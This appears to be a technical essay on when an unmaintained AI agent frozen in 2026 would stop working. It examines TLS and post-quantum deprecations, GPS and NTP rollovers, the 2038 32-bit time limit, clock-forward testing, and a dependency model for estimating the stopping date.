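As of July 2026, the IETF had set no date for retiring TLS 1.2. Its replacement, TLS 1.3, came out in August 2018. Adding 9.5 years to that date gives February 2028, and adding 17.5 years gives February 2036.

Servers may drop TLS 1.2 more slowly than they dropped TLS 1.0. TLS 1.2 is still secure with the right settings, so operators have less reason to hurry. In Helme's crawl, 11% of the sites supported nothing newer, so current browsers couldn't connect to them if they dropped TLS 1.2. But old clients may be less of an obstacle this time. When Cloudflare announced that it would remove older versions from its API, over 96% of the API's traffic already used TLS 1.2 or later. Because OpenSSL added TLS 1.3 so quickly, the share of clients without it should become similarly small sooner than the share without TLS 1.2 did.

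From 14 December 2026, the client-testing tool How's My SSL? will rate any client that connects with TLS 1.2 as "Bad", according to its *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026). The tool will still accept the connection.

Most clients last updated in 2026 would keep working after servers drop TLS 1.2, because they would use TLS 1.3. The exceptions are programs that bundle an old TLS library and programs configured to use only TLS 1.2. An agent of either kind that relies on a hosted model stops working when the model company drops TLS 1.2, even if other software on its machine can use TLS 1.3.

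TLS 1.3 has no replacement yet, and the 2026 edition of its standard revises it without creating a new version. Even if a replacement came out in 2027 and removal followed as quickly as it ever has, the first removals of TLS 1.3 would come in 2036 or 2037.

#### Post-quantum key exchange

A change of algorithms could therefore affect a TLS 1.3 client before the removal of TLS 1.3 does. At the start of a connection, client and server use a key exchange to agree on a key that an eavesdropper can't work out. Nearly all servers have used elliptic-curve methods for this, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Someone could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

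The remedy in use combines X25519, an elliptic-curve key exchange, with ML-KEM, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker has to break both. TLS offers this hybrid only in version 1.3.

In June 2026, 358,115 of the sites in Helme's crawl negotiated the hybrid, about 44% of all that responded and 62% of those that used TLS 1.3. F5's earlier survey of the top million sites, *The State of Post-Quantum Crypto (PQC) on the Web*, found it on only 8.6%. Helme attributes its spread to Cloudflare and Google, which turned it on by default for the many sites they serve. Most of those sites' owners did nothing to enable it, and they might also do nothing if the same companies one day turned the older method off.

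These sites choose the hybrid when a client offers it, but they can still use X25519 alone with an older client that doesn't, just as a server with TLS 1.3 can choose TLS 1.2. The crawl offered the hybrid every time, so it didn't measure how many sites would refuse a client without it. The command `openssl s_client -connect HOST:443 -groups X25519` tests one server by offering only X25519.

How's My SSL? notes that Google and Cloudflare have set 2029 as the date for completing their move to post-quantum cryptography. A company can complete this move by offering the new methods everywhere while still accepting the old ones from clients that support nothing else, so the date doesn't mean that either company will cut off older clients that year. It is still a reasonable year to start checking whether they have.

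Any such cut-off would block some clients frozen in 2026 but not others. A program with OpenSSL 3.5 or later can use the hybrid, but one with OpenSSL 3.0 can't, even if both were last updated on the same day.

#### The retirement of RSA and elliptic curves

Quantum computers also threaten the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures on certificates. Almost every certificate in Helme's crawl had one of these two kinds of key, with 306,042 using RSA and 340,498 using elliptic curves.

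NIST, the US standards agency, proposed dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve methods in a November 2024 draft. The draft would deprecate the weaker forms after 2030, so US government systems could still use them but would have to accept the risk. These forms include RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which 263,394 of Helme's sites used. After 2035, the draft would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve methods of every key size for both signatures and key exchange.

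These dates are proposals for government systems, and no server will enforce them automatically, but they could still influence operators outside government. Cloudflare cited NIST and the payment card industry when it dropped TLS 1.0 and 1.1, and Moriarty and Farrell noted that various government and industry rules already required organisations to avoid both versions.

A site can keep old clients connected during the change by holding two certificates, one with the old kind of signature and one with the new. At the start of the handshake, the client sends a list of the signature types it can check, and the server picks the matching certificate. This works until the operator stops renewing the old certificate or certificate authorities stop issuing that kind. A frozen client that can't check the new signatures then fails to connect, whatever its TLS version.

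Even if someone built a working quantum computer, that client would keep connecting until servers withdrew the old certificates. Until then, it would also accept a forged certificate from anyone able to break RSA.

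## GPS week rollovers, and whether a wrong date can reach a server

The estimates for certificates depend on the machine's clock being right. Many clocks ultimately get the date from the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system. The week counter in its main civil signal returns to zero about every 20 years. The rollover of April 2019 shut down a city's wireless network and seems to have delayed several airliners. Most servers have no GPS receiver, so a wrong GPS date can reach them only through other machines.

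### The arithmetic of the week counter

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a count of seconds within that week. In the original civil signal the week number has 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and starts again after 2¹⁰ = 1,024 weeks. That is 7,168 days, or about 19.6 years. Counting from the start of GPS time gives these rollovers:

- 6 January 1980 + 7,168 days = 22 August 1999
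- 22 August 1999 + 7,168 days = 7 April 2019
- 7 April 2019 + 7,168 days = 21 November 2038

GPS time leaves out leap seconds and was 18 seconds ahead of UTC by 2019, so the second rollover came at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April that year. For the same reason, the US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* gives the date of the next rollover as 20 November 2038.

Newer GPS signals use a 13-bit week number, which rolls over every 8,192 weeks (about 157 years), first in 2137. This doesn't help a receiver that reads only the original signal.

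The original GPS signal doesn't include the number of earlier rollovers. The U.S. Navy leaves it to the receiver or its software to account for them. A receiver that gets this wrong may still give the right position, because it calculates position from time differences. Its owner could navigate with it for years without noticing the wrong date.

### Pivot dates

Many receivers work out the full week number from a pivot, a week that the manufacturer has written into the firmware. If the satellites broadcast week *w* and the pivot is week *p*, counted from 1980, the receiver calculates:

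full week = *p* + ((*w* − *p*) mod 1,024)

The answer is right from week *p* to week *p* + 1,023. One week later it drops back to *p*, which is 1,024 weeks too early.

*GPS Week Number Rollover*, by the time-server maker Meinberg, gives the example of a receiver with a pivot of 860, the week that began on 30 June 1996. The satellites broadcast 860 again in week 1,884, which began on 14 February 2016, so the receiver's date would have gone back to June 1996 that day. Powers's *Timing Criticality & GPS 1024 Week Rollover* (2017) reports that some receivers did fail on that date. Powers, who headed GPS timing operations at the US Naval Observatory, also lists failures in December 2014, August 2016 and July 2017, all well away from an official rollover. The manufacturer had told users to upgrade before the July 2017 failure, but many didn't check.

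A pivot therefore gives each model, or even each firmware version, its own rollover date. According to the documentation for NTPsec, a time-keeping software project, manufacturers typically use the firmware's release date as the pivot. Firmware released in October 2026 would then work until about May 2046. But manufacturers don't publish their pivots, and as of 2018 NTPsec's developers knew of no receiver that would report its own.

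The iPhone 5 shows that an estimate based on the release date can be wrong by years. Apple's *Update your iPhone 5 to resume using App Store, iCloud, email, web* gives 3 November 2019 as the date on which phones without an update would fail. That is exactly 30 weeks after the GPS rollover, which suggests a pivot in March 2000. Apple introduced the phone in 2012, so an estimate based on its release date would have been 2032.

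Meinberg's own receivers don't need a pivot while they have power. They keep a 16-bit week number, add one each week, and save the date in a clock with a backup battery. If that battery fails and the power goes off, the receiver may start in the wrong 1,024-week cycle, and somebody has to set the date by hand. An unmaintained receiver of this kind has no fixed rollover date, but it depends on an ageing battery to keep the date through a power cut.

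### What failed in April 2019

New York City's wireless network, NYCWiN, connected police, fire and other city services through several hundred radio sites. It failed on 6 April 2019, and the city did not fully restore it until 17 April. Gartner's *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019), which the city commissioned, found that the outage affected about ten agencies. According to StateScoop's *NYC works to reboot wireless network after GPS update crashed it*, the city could not use some police licence-plate readers, program traffic lights or communicate with remote sanitation and parks sites.

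The radio sites had to stay closely synchronised, and each took its time from a GPS receiver with outdated firmware. After the rollover, the receivers lost their lock on the satellites. The sites kept running on stored time and location data, then dropped out one by one overnight as those data expired.

A firmware update that could have prevented the outage was available beforehand, and the US Department of Homeland Security had warned GPS users a year earlier. But installing the update required the city's contractor, Northrop Grumman, to visit every site, and nobody raised this with the city before the rollover. Gartner partly blames the city's slow progress in replacing the network. In January 2016, the city had asked agencies to leave NYCWiN by June 2019, so the equipment was near the end of its life but still in use.

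Gartner based these findings on documents and 51 interviews, and did not forensically examine the equipment. The immediate cause still seems clear from the timing and the alerts from the sites. NYCWiN cost over $40 million a year to operate and maintain, yet the software in its receivers had gone unmaintained.

Other networks may last longer without GPS. In Tom's Guide's *GPS Flaw* (2019), a former telecoms technician said that network clocks can run on their own for days, and that the 1999 rollover had caused no errors on the clocks he monitored. That would be long enough to outlast a brief fault, but not a receiver that stays wrong until somebody updates it.

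Inglis (2019), in *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7*, collected reports of other failures. In one, 19 automated weather stations run by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, stayed out of service until workers could reach them.

The evidence about aircraft is weaker. Honeywell supplies the flight management software for Boeing's 777 and 787. A report by the news site Ars Technica, reposted by the RNT Foundation, describes a KLM 777 that left Amsterdam seven hours late and delayed or cancelled flights on as many as 15 Boeing aircraft in China. Much of this came from social media, though flight data confirmed some of the delays. One photograph, which Tom's Guide could not verify, appeared to show the date 22 August 1999 on a 787 cockpit display, exactly 1,024 weeks too early.

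Three weeks earlier, Honeywell had told operators in its *Service Information Letter Briefing GPS Week Rollover* (2019) that its GPS sensors would work as specified during the rollover. That statement and the reports could both be accurate, because a sensor can meet its specification while the software that reads it gets the date wrong.

### The gpsd fault of October 2021

A wrong GPS date can also come from a programming mistake. Gpsd is a free program that reads GPS receivers and passes their data to other software, including time servers. In October 2019, its maintainer, Gary Miller, added code that would subtract 1,024 weeks from the date after GPS week 2,180. When that week ended on 24 October 2021, the date on affected machines would jump back to March 2002. *Keeping Track of Time* (Tok, 2021) traces the fault to code meant to catch implausible dates.

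In *GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)*, Zeimetz (2021) forwarded Miller's warning of 26 July, which gave users three months' notice. The fault affected GPSD versions 3.20 to 3.22. In its alert *GPS Daemon (GPSD) Rollover Bug* (2021), the US cybersecurity agency CISA told operators to install 3.23. These warnings came before 23 October, so they don't show how many servers went wrong.

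Version 3.19 did not have this fault, so a machine last updated in mid-2019 was safer in this respect than one last updated in 2020. The failure date was in the program's code, and even the maintainer didn't notice it for almost two years. Nobody could have found it from the GPS specification, because the next official rollover was 17 years away.

### From a receiver to a server's clock

Most servers set their clocks over the internet with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). *iHorology* (2020) describes how the time reaches them:

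1. A GPS receiver or an atomic clock supplies the time.
2. A "stratum 1" time server reads it through a direct connection.
3. Stratum 2 servers get the time from stratum 1 over the network, and stratum 3 servers get it from stratum 2.
4. An ordinary machine asks one or more of these servers for the time and adjusts its system clock.

The machine records when it sends a request (*t*₁) and when the reply arrives (*t*₄). The server records when it receives the request (*t*₂) and when it replies (*t*₃). The machine then estimates how far its clock is from the server's:

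offset = ((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2

If the request and reply take equally long, the travel time cancels out of the offset. A server that is 1,024 weeks behind gives an offset of about −619 million seconds, which should be easy to reject.

The main protection is to compare the time from several servers. *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices* (Reilly, Stenn and Sibold, 2019) recommends at least four independent sources. With one source, the client has nothing to compare it with, and if two disagree, it can't tell which is right. A third lets it reject one bad source, and a fourth leaves three if one fails. This works only if the sources don't share the same fault. Receivers with the same chipset or firmware could all reach their pivot on the same day, and several time servers could run the same faulty version of gpsd.

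Under NTP's specification, a client should also quit if the offset is more than 1,000 seconds. The machine then keeps time by its own clock, which may drift by minutes a year or more, but this drift usually takes a long time to make certificate checks fail.

This protection can fail if the operating system automatically restarts the NTP client and the client doesn't apply the limit at startup. The client rejects the wrong date, quits, restarts and accepts it. Reilly and colleagues say an attacker could exploit this, but a faulty time server could have the same effect.

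They also recommend that NTP software reject any date earlier than the day it was compiled. This would block a 1,024-week jump backwards unless the software was more than 19 years old. This check matters most for small devices without a battery-backed clock, because they must fetch the date each time they start and have no earlier time to compare it with.

### What a wrong clock does to certificate checks

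If the real time is *t* and the clock is wrong by *e*, a client accepts a certificate's dates only when

notBefore ≤ *t* + *e* ≤ notAfter

A 90-day certificate issued 30 days ago passes a client's date check if the clock is up to 30 days slow or 60 days fast. With a 47-day certificate of the same age, the clock can be at most 17 days fast. An error of 1,024 weeks in either direction is far outside these limits, so the client rejects the current certificates of ordinary sites.

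A wrong clock can also make a client accept a certificate that expired years ago, if the false date falls within the certificate's validity period. Reilly and colleagues warn about this use of expired credentials. The wrong date wouldn't restore the client's access to ordinary sites, because they present current certificates.

The server's clock matters less, since a server doesn't normally check the dates on its own certificate. But if the server requires a certificate from the client, a wrong date on the server can make it reject a valid certificate. Tok adds that one-time passwords and Kerberos, a login system common on company networks, also fail when the two machines' clocks differ too much.

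After its rollover, the iPhone 5 lost web browsing, email and the App Store, which Apple says rely on the correct date and time. It also lost over-the-air updates, so the owner had to repair it by connecting it to a computer. The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024) reports a similar failure without a rollover. Ken Munro, founder of a British security firm, said that false GPS signals had moved an airliner's clocks forward by years and cut off its encrypted communications. He said engineers took weeks to reset its systems by hand. Munro did not name the airline, so others can't easily check his account.

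A server has a better chance of recovering by itself. NTP doesn't use certificates in its standard configuration, so the server can still request the time when every HTTPS connection fails. But if its clock is 19 years behind, the 1,000-second limit on clock changes that should have rejected the wrong date can also block the correction.

### Network time's own rollover in 2036

NTP has a rollover too. Its messages store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1900, which returns to zero at 06:28:16 UTC on 7 February 2036, just under two years before 32-bit Unix time reaches its limit.

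The usual NTP program for servers, ntpd, also relies on a pivot, according to NTPsec. It chooses the 136-year cycle that puts the received time closest to the date the program was compiled. This works for up to half a cycle, or 68 years, so a copy compiled in 2026 should interpret the time correctly until about 2094.

Simpler clients may not do this. The documentation of eCos, an operating system for embedded devices, warns that its clock will jump back to 1900 when the first NTP message arrives after the rollover. Comparing several time servers won't help, because they will all correctly send the same small number. A device with this fault would reject current certificates because they would appear to start more than a century in the future.

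### Which agents depend on a receiver

An agent that calls a hosted model from a rented server normally has no GPS receiver. The server's clock follows time servers whose operators have good reason to replace a receiver that gives the wrong date. If a wrong date still reaches the agent's server, the agent can't call its model until the clock is corrected. On Linux, `chronyc sources` or `ntpq -p`, depending on the NTP client, lists the time servers that a machine uses.

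An agent on a company's own network may be more exposed. Some organisations run a time server with a GPS receiver, and both that server and the agent's machine may be unmaintained. If the machine gets its time only from that server, a hosted-model agent could stop outright once the receiver passes its pivot date. A self-hosted agent that calls its model without TLS would lose only its HTTPS tools, unless a scheduler starts each run. In that case, a backwards jump in the clock could delay the next run by 19 years.

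Agents on ships, vehicles or remote stations may take the date directly from a GPS receiver and have no other source. If so, the list of freeze dates needs a separate entry for the receiver's firmware.

An agent can also depend on GPS receivers that it never reads. An agent whose only internet connection ran through NYCWiN would have gone offline in April 2019, even if its own clock had the correct date.

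## The 2038 limit: finding 32-bit times and testing by moving the clock forward

Many older systems store Unix time in a signed 32-bit number, which reaches its maximum on 19 January 2038. A better time source can correct a wrong GPS date, but it can't fix this limit, which is in the machine's own software. Most current computers have a 64-bit system clock, but some of the programs, databases and file formats on them still use 32-bit times.

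### The overflow in numbers

A signed 32-bit number uses half of its 2³² values for negative numbers, so its highest value is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. As a count of seconds, that is:

2,147,483,647 s = 24,855 days + 3 h 14 min 7 s

A signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970 reaches its limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. In binary, the count is then a zero followed by 31 ones. Adding one second turns it into a one followed by 31 zeros, which normally represents −2,147,483,648. As a date, that is 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

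The clock is now 2³² seconds, or about 136 years, slow. Some systems may go back to 1970 instead, according to *Epochalypse Now*, a guide by the security company Kaspersky.

The effect on a program depends on what it does with the time. Suppose a task starts at 03:14:00 and takes ten seconds. A program that reads both times from the 32-bit clock and subtracts them as wider numbers gets:

−2,147,483,646 − 2,147,483,640 = −4,294,967,286 s

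The task appears to have taken minus 136 years. A program that does the whole subtraction in 32 bits may get the correct answer of ten, because the result wraps around a second time and cancels the error.

Scheduled jobs can fail in two ways. If a job is due at 03:30 and its due time is stored in a wider field than the 32-bit clock, it may never run, because the clock goes back to 1901 about sixteen minutes before the job is due. If the due time is also a 32-bit number, it becomes a date in 1901 when the program calculates it, and the program may run the job immediately because the job appears overdue. Timers that count from the machine's last start, rather than from 1970, don't have this problem.

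When a clock goes back to 1901, its time of day also falls 6 hours and 28 minutes behind, because 2³² seconds is not a whole number of days. A light set to come on at 7 pm every day would then come on at about 1:28 am, although Kaspersky suggests it might keep working normally.

Certificates are the bigger problem for a machine that uses the internet. A client whose clock reads 1901 treats every current certificate as not yet valid. Kaspersky points out that this would cut a device off from most communications even if its main program handled dates correctly. An agent that relies on a hosted model would stop completely on such a machine, and fetching the time again would not restart it.

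### Where 32-bit times survive

Whether a machine has the fault depends on the width of each field that holds a time, so you can't tell just from whether its processor is 32-bit or 64-bit.

Programs written in C, and many that depend on C libraries, store Unix time in a type called `time_t`, whose width is fixed when the program is built. APNIC's *The last time* (2026) explains that an old 32-bit program still takes a 32-bit time from the operating system after it is moved to a 64-bit machine. Some 32-bit Windows programs have the same limit, although Windows itself doesn't.

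File systems store file dates in their own fields, so their limits differ. The older Linux file systems ext2 and ext3 can't store dates past the 2038 limit, while ext4 and XFS can if the administrator created or converted them with the right options. Apple's older HFS+ can store dates until February 2040, and FAT32, common on memory cards, until the end of 2107. A file system that reaches its limit can give new files wrong dates, though it doesn't change the machine's clock. A backup program that copies only recent changes might then skip those files.

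The TIMESTAMP column type in the MySQL database has the 2038 limit, but MySQL's DATETIME type and PostgreSQL's standard timestamp types do not. Some data formats and protocols also have the limit. *Open-Source Community Tackling Y2K38 Epoch* (DeMaio, 2026) names XML-RPC, which programs use to call each other over a network, and SNMP, which administrators use to monitor equipment.

The hardest cases to find are 64-bit programs that copy a time into a 32-bit field. In an example published by Columbia University (2020), a Mac displayed a file dated January 2103 as 24 November 1966. The real date is 4,197,067,200 seconds after the start of 1970, and subtracting 2³² gives −97,900,096, which corresponds to the 1966 date. macOS stores times in 64 bits, so the writer suspected an old 32-bit variable in the code that lists files. A Linux machine showed the date correctly.

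| Where the time is stored | Limit | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Program or library built for 32 bits | 2038, unless somebody built it with 64-bit time | `file PROGRAM` shows whether it is 32-bit |
| The system's own `date` command | 2038 on many 32-bit systems | `date -u -d @2147483648` should print 03:14:08 on 19 January 2038 |
| ext2, ext3, and ext4 with 128-byte inodes | 2038 | `tune2fs -l DEVICE` shows the inode size; ext4 needs 256 bytes or more |
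| XFS without the "bigtime" option | 2038 | `xfs_info MOUNTPOINT` should show `bigtime=1` |
| MySQL TIMESTAMP column | 2038 | List the column types in the database |
| File format or protocol | 2038 if the field is signed, 2106 if unsigned | Save a date in 2039 and read it back |
| 32-bit field inside a 64-bit program | 2038 if signed, 2106 if unsigned | Search the code for times stored as `int`, or run it with the clock set forward |

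Programming languages can have their own date limits. *perl*, a bug report from the developers of the Linux distribution openSUSE, gives a one-line check for Perl: `perl -MConfig -e 'print "$Config{sGMTIME_max}\n"'`. On their 32-bit systems it printed 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer.

Changing a 32-bit time field from signed to unsigned extends its range 68 years past 2038, but the field can no longer store dates before 1970. The developers of the GNU C library made this change to its login records, which had 32-bit times even on 64-bit PCs.

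### The repair in Linux, the C libraries and Debian

64-bit Linux already had a 64-bit system clock. On 32-bit machines, developers had to fix the kernel (the core of the operating system) first, then the C library that programs use to call the kernel, and then the programs themselves.

The new kernel functions took their final form in Linux 5.1, according to Linaro's *the end of an era*. In the January 2020 *y2038* thread on the Linux kernel mailing list, Arnd Bergmann, who did much of the work, named Linux 5.6 as the first release suitable for a 32-bit system meant to run past 2038. He had also adapted the changes for Linux 5.4. His main condition was that every program on the system be compiled with a 64-bit `time_t`.

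The small C library musl, common in containers and embedded devices, made 64-bit time the default for newly compiled programs in version 1.2.0. It gave the new functions different internal names so that existing programs could still use the old ones (musl, 2020). Alpine Linux, which uses musl, switched in version 3.13.

The GNU C library, which most larger distributions use, added 64-bit time for 32-bit systems in version 2.34, announced on 1 August 2021 (O'Donell, 2021, *The GNU C Library version 2.34 is now available*). But programs got 64-bit time only if whoever built them turned it on (ariadne.space, December 2021, *glibc is still not Y2038 compliant by default*), so two 32-bit programs compiled on the same day could have different limits.

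A distribution can't change its programs one at a time either, because a library that expects a 32-bit time will misread a 64-bit one. *Debian discusses how to handle 2038* (Edge, 2020) reports that, by Bergmann's count, about a third of Debian's library packages needed rebuilding. One developer hoped to have a version for 32-bit ARM processors ready for Debian 11 in 2021.

It took four years longer. Langasek (2024) told developers on 2 February that the change was under way in Debian's experimental section, and Giraud (2024) announced on 27 February that it had reached "unstable", where Debian prepares its next release. Langasek counted 1,248 source packages whose libraries needed new names so that old and new versions couldn't be confused. The change was released in Debian 13 in August 2025.

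Debian (2025) now has 64-bit time on every processor type except i386, the old 32-bit PC. Debian left i386 unchanged because the i386 version is mainly for running old software, which the change would break. On 32-bit ARM, users must rebuild any software from outside Debian and check for "possibly silent data loss".

The freeze date therefore matters for a small ARM computer. If its last update was to Debian 12, it will reach 2038 with 32-bit time. With Debian 13, the system itself should keep working, though an old program that the owner added might not. Even a recent build may still use 32-bit time, because developers can switch 64-bit time off. GNU's *Avoiding the year 2038 problem* describes an option to do this for programs that depend on libraries needing the old format, and warns that those programs will then mishandle dates past the 2038 limit.

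### Why failures begin before 2038

A program that calculates a date ten years ahead reaches the limit ten years early. In general, the first failure comes on 19 January 2038 minus however far ahead the program looks:

| What a program with 32-bit times calculates | When it starts to fail |
|---|---|
| The final payment on a new 30-year bond | January 2008 |
| The expiry of a new 20-year certificate | January 2018 |
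| A timeout of 500 million seconds | 17 March 2022 |
| The deletion date of a backup kept for 15 years | January 2023 |

Programmers sometimes set a very long timeout like this one when they want no timeout at all. In *Mozilla on the coming version-100 apocalypse*, a reader with the username suckfish (2022) calculated that the point a billion seconds before the limit fell in May 2006, and recalled earlier reports of trouble at that time.

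A reader of Edge's article ran into this problem early, in a script on a 32-bit ARM machine that listed the expiry dates of their organisation's keys and certificates. By February 2020 the script had already found some with expiry dates after 2038, which the `date` command couldn't display, although the certificates themselves were fine.

The same mistake inside a TLS client could do more damage. GlobalSign's Root R4 expires at exactly 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, presumably because GlobalSign wanted to stay within the limit. Newer roots expire after it, ISRG Root X2 in September 2040 and GlobalSign's Root R46 in 2046. A client that converts X2's expiry date to signed 32-bit seconds gets a date in August 1904. If it checks the dates of its roots, it would reject X2 today as long expired. Some TLS libraries avoid this by comparing the dates without converting them to seconds.

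A 32-bit client with this fault may work for years because its servers depend on older roots. It then fails when a server moves to a newer root, even if that root is in the client's trust store. Someone investigating the failure could easily blame the trust store.

### Setting the clock past the limit

Reading documentation won't reveal every 32-bit field, so the most direct test is to set the clock forward and run the software. Kaspersky advises never doing this on a machine in use, making a backup first, and keeping the false date away from other systems. For an agent, the test could go like this:

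1. Copy the whole machine, including its data, into a virtual machine.
2. Disconnect the copy from the network and turn off time synchronisation, so that nothing resets its clock.
3. Run the agent's normal work with today's date and save the results.
4. Set the clock to 03:00 UTC on 19 January 2038 and let the work run past 03:14:07.
5. Restart the copy with its clock on 20 January and repeat the work, because some programs check the date only when they start.
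6. Compare the results, logs, file dates and scheduled jobs with those of the first run.

In the virtual-machine program QEMU, the option `-rtc base=2038-01-20T00:00:00` starts the copy with its clock set to that date. If a failure also appears in an extra run set to 18 January, before the limit, it probably comes from something else, such as an expired certificate, or from a program that works with dates a few days ahead.

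A self-hosted agent's model can go into the copy with everything else. If the agent uses a hosted model, the copy needs a stand-in for it, such as a small local server that returns saved replies. That server needs a certificate valid in 2038, and the copy's trust store needs the matching root. Connecting the copy to the real model company wouldn't test the 2038 limit, because the company's current certificate would appear to have expired years ago.

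### What openSUSE's tests found

openSUSE's developers began finding 2038 faults while testing for something else. Bernhard M. Wiedemann checks whether packages give identical results when he builds them at different dates. His usual second date is 16 years ahead, which is how long he expects some software to stay in use, as he explains in a bug report to openSUSE. From 2022 onwards, that meant 2038.

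In openSUSE's *reproducible builds status 2022-08* (2022), he reported trying to build 14,469 packages. Of these, 63 failed for one reason or another, 37 more than the month before. He had just got the packages' own test suites running with a future date, which may explain some of the increase. His notes mark 13 packages as failing to build in 2038:

| Type of software | Packages |
|---|---|
| Backup and file copying | BorgBackup, rsync |
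| Version control | An extension for Mercurial |
| Compilers and build tools | Nim, ccache |
| Python and Perl libraries | bson, heatclient, wtf-peewee, Time::Moment, DBD::MariaDB |
| Network services | memcached, Tor |
| System administration | The core of YaST |

The 13 packages are under 0.1% of those he tried, but his notes weren't a full count. He also noted that Mercurial rejected a date because it "exceeds 32 bits", while the MariaDB database server logged an error that it didn't support dates after 2038. An agent that keeps its records in such a database could stop even on a 64-bit machine with the right time.

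A failed build doesn't always mean that the program will fail in use. In an earlier message, Bernhard M. Wiedemann (2018) estimated that 90% of the future-date faults he had found broke only the tests. For example, his *systemd fails to build in 2038* traces one failure to a test that assumed 31 December 2037 was still in the future. That failure involved no overflow in systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems.

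A successful build is weak evidence too. Wiedemann expected "more and worse" problems because he had looked only at builds, and a package's tests cover only part of what it does. openSUSE's later *Explore possibilities for a time-shifted test environment* discusses running a complete system with its clock set to 2038, which would come closer to an agent's normal work.

DeMaio reported on more recent openSUSE tests in January 2026. With the clock set to 2038, many packages failed, including editors, compilers, desktop toolkits and system components, and in some cases the machine could no longer correctly report how long it had been running. DeMaio gives no totals. Wiedemann (2026), in *2026-01*, a draft for a monthly report, describes "dozens" of affected places even on 64-bit machines, usually because a programmer stored the seconds in an `int`.

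The developers have fixed several of these faults, but programmers can easily introduce new ones. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind that report, Wiedemann has talked to the developers of GCC, a widely used compiler, about a warning for code that mixes an `int` with a `time_t`. The warning would help only with code that somebody is still compiling.

If the copy passes these tests, its owner knows only that the software on it can handle the date, not what other people's servers will do. By 2038, the model company may have moved to a root certificate the agent lacks, dropped the newest TLS version the agent supports, or withdrawn the model it requests. One of the company's own systems might fail when the date rolls over, though its staff would presumably repair it. The tests also leave out wrong dates from time servers, whose own counter rolls over in 2036.

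### Embedded devices

Two security researchers, Trey Darley and Pedro Umbelino, founded the Epochalypse Project, a volunteer effort to find and repair systems with the 2038 fault. They worry most about embedded devices, the small computers inside equipment such as pumps, cameras and factory machines. In the summary of their hack.lu conference talk, *2038 is gonna be epoch!* (2025), they argue that people will have to take much of this equipment out of service, test it in a laboratory and repair it before the date.

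In *Forward to the Past*, Umbelino (2026) reports figures from Bitsight, the security company where he works. About 200,000 public time servers exposed enough information for Bitsight to assess them, and almost 60% of these ran 32-bit operating systems. Bitsight also found around 500,000 devices using Boa, a small embedded web server that its developers stopped maintaining in 2005.

These cases are only suspected, because Bitsight inferred the risk from the type of system, and a 32-bit system can use 64-bit time. The time servers came from a sample of about 1.5 million, and those that reveal details about themselves may be older than the rest. The Boa figure is more worrying, because Boa almost always runs on 32-bit systems and a device that still has it has probably had few updates of any kind. Neither count includes devices that aren't reachable from the internet.

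Umbelino estimates that replacing 50,000 of the gauges that monitor fuel tanks would take three to six years and cost $1 billion to $1.8 billion. Some of these gauges have a confirmed fault that an attacker could trigger now by feeding them a false date. Kaspersky describes one model whose console can fail this way, locking staff out of its management page. Even without an attack, the fault will appear in such a device by 2038.

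Others think the alarm is exaggerated. One user on the FreeBSD Forums says nearly all major systems have already dealt with the problem. FreeBSD finished moving every processor type except i386 to 64-bit time in 2017. Another user expects most 32-bit equipment to be gone by 2038. Kaspersky agrees that current versions of Linux, macOS, iOS and Windows have the groundwork for a fix, but says many applications and embedded devices still need work.

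The reply is convincing for an ordinary 64-bit server, where the remaining faults are in particular programs and data, but much less so for industrial equipment. Bergmann pointed out in 2020 that a machine built that year for a 40-year life could work perfectly for 18 years and then suddenly break. Manufacturers still sell 32-bit processors for embedded use, so some of the 32-bit equipment that will be running in 2038 hasn't been built yet.

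APNIC expects the date to pass without much drama, as the year 2000 did, provided that operators update their systems well in advance. An unmaintained device won't get those updates, so if its software stores the time in signed 32 bits, it may malfunction on the date unless somebody replaces it first.

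## Judging which dates would stop an abandoned agent

An abandoned agent stops outright on the first date it loses something its loop needs and can't replace. Estimating that date means listing what the loop needs, putting a date or a range on each item, and noting what the agent could switch to without help. For a hosted-model agent frozen in December 2026, the fixed dates give a range of 2030 to 2036, though an unpaid account or a withdrawn model would probably stop it sooner.

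### The calculation

A hosted-model agent can't complete its loop without:

- a working machine with power and an internet connection
- a way to look up the model company's address
- a roughly correct clock
- a certificate path to a root in its trust store
- a TLS version and algorithms that the company's server accepts
- an account with money or credit in it
- a model that the company still offers
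- at least one working tool

Any of these may have substitutes, and an item fails only when its last substitute does. The estimate is therefore:

stopping time = min over essential dependencies *d* of (max over substitutes *s* for *d* of the date on which *s* fails)

Suppose an agent's account is paid up until June 2028, and its program can use either of two models, one of which the company will withdraw in 2027 and the other in 2029. The agent has a model until 2029, but its account runs out first, so it stops in June 2028.

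A substitute counts only if the program would switch to it by itself. A second model provider counts if it is already set up in the program's configuration, but not if the operator merely could have signed up with it.

A prepaid account has no fixed end date. The number of days it lasts is its balance divided by daily spending, so an agent that runs twice as often may last half as long.

Many of the other dates are ranges. Moving a date later never makes the result earlier, so putting all the earliest dates into the formula gives the early end of the estimate, and putting in all the latest dates gives the late end.

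The same method works with probabilities. Let *Fₛ*(*t*) be the chance that substitute *s* has failed by time *t*. If the failures are independent, then

P(agent still running at *t*) = product over *d* of (1 − product over *s* of *Fₛ*(*t*))

Suppose an agent has five essential dependencies with no substitutes, and each has a 90% chance of lasting until 2032. The agent's chance of lasting that long is 0.9⁵, or 59%, if failures are independent. An agent with many fairly safe dependencies can therefore have a poor chance of lasting. But failures are often not independent. If two model companies use the same certificate authority, a frozen client could lose access to both at about the same time.

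### What the model companies' servers require

Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, because the major browsers require it. ct-radar, a search service for these logs, lists certificates for api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs call Anthropic's Claude models. Let's Encrypt and Google Trust Services issued these certificates, which expired around the middle of 2025.

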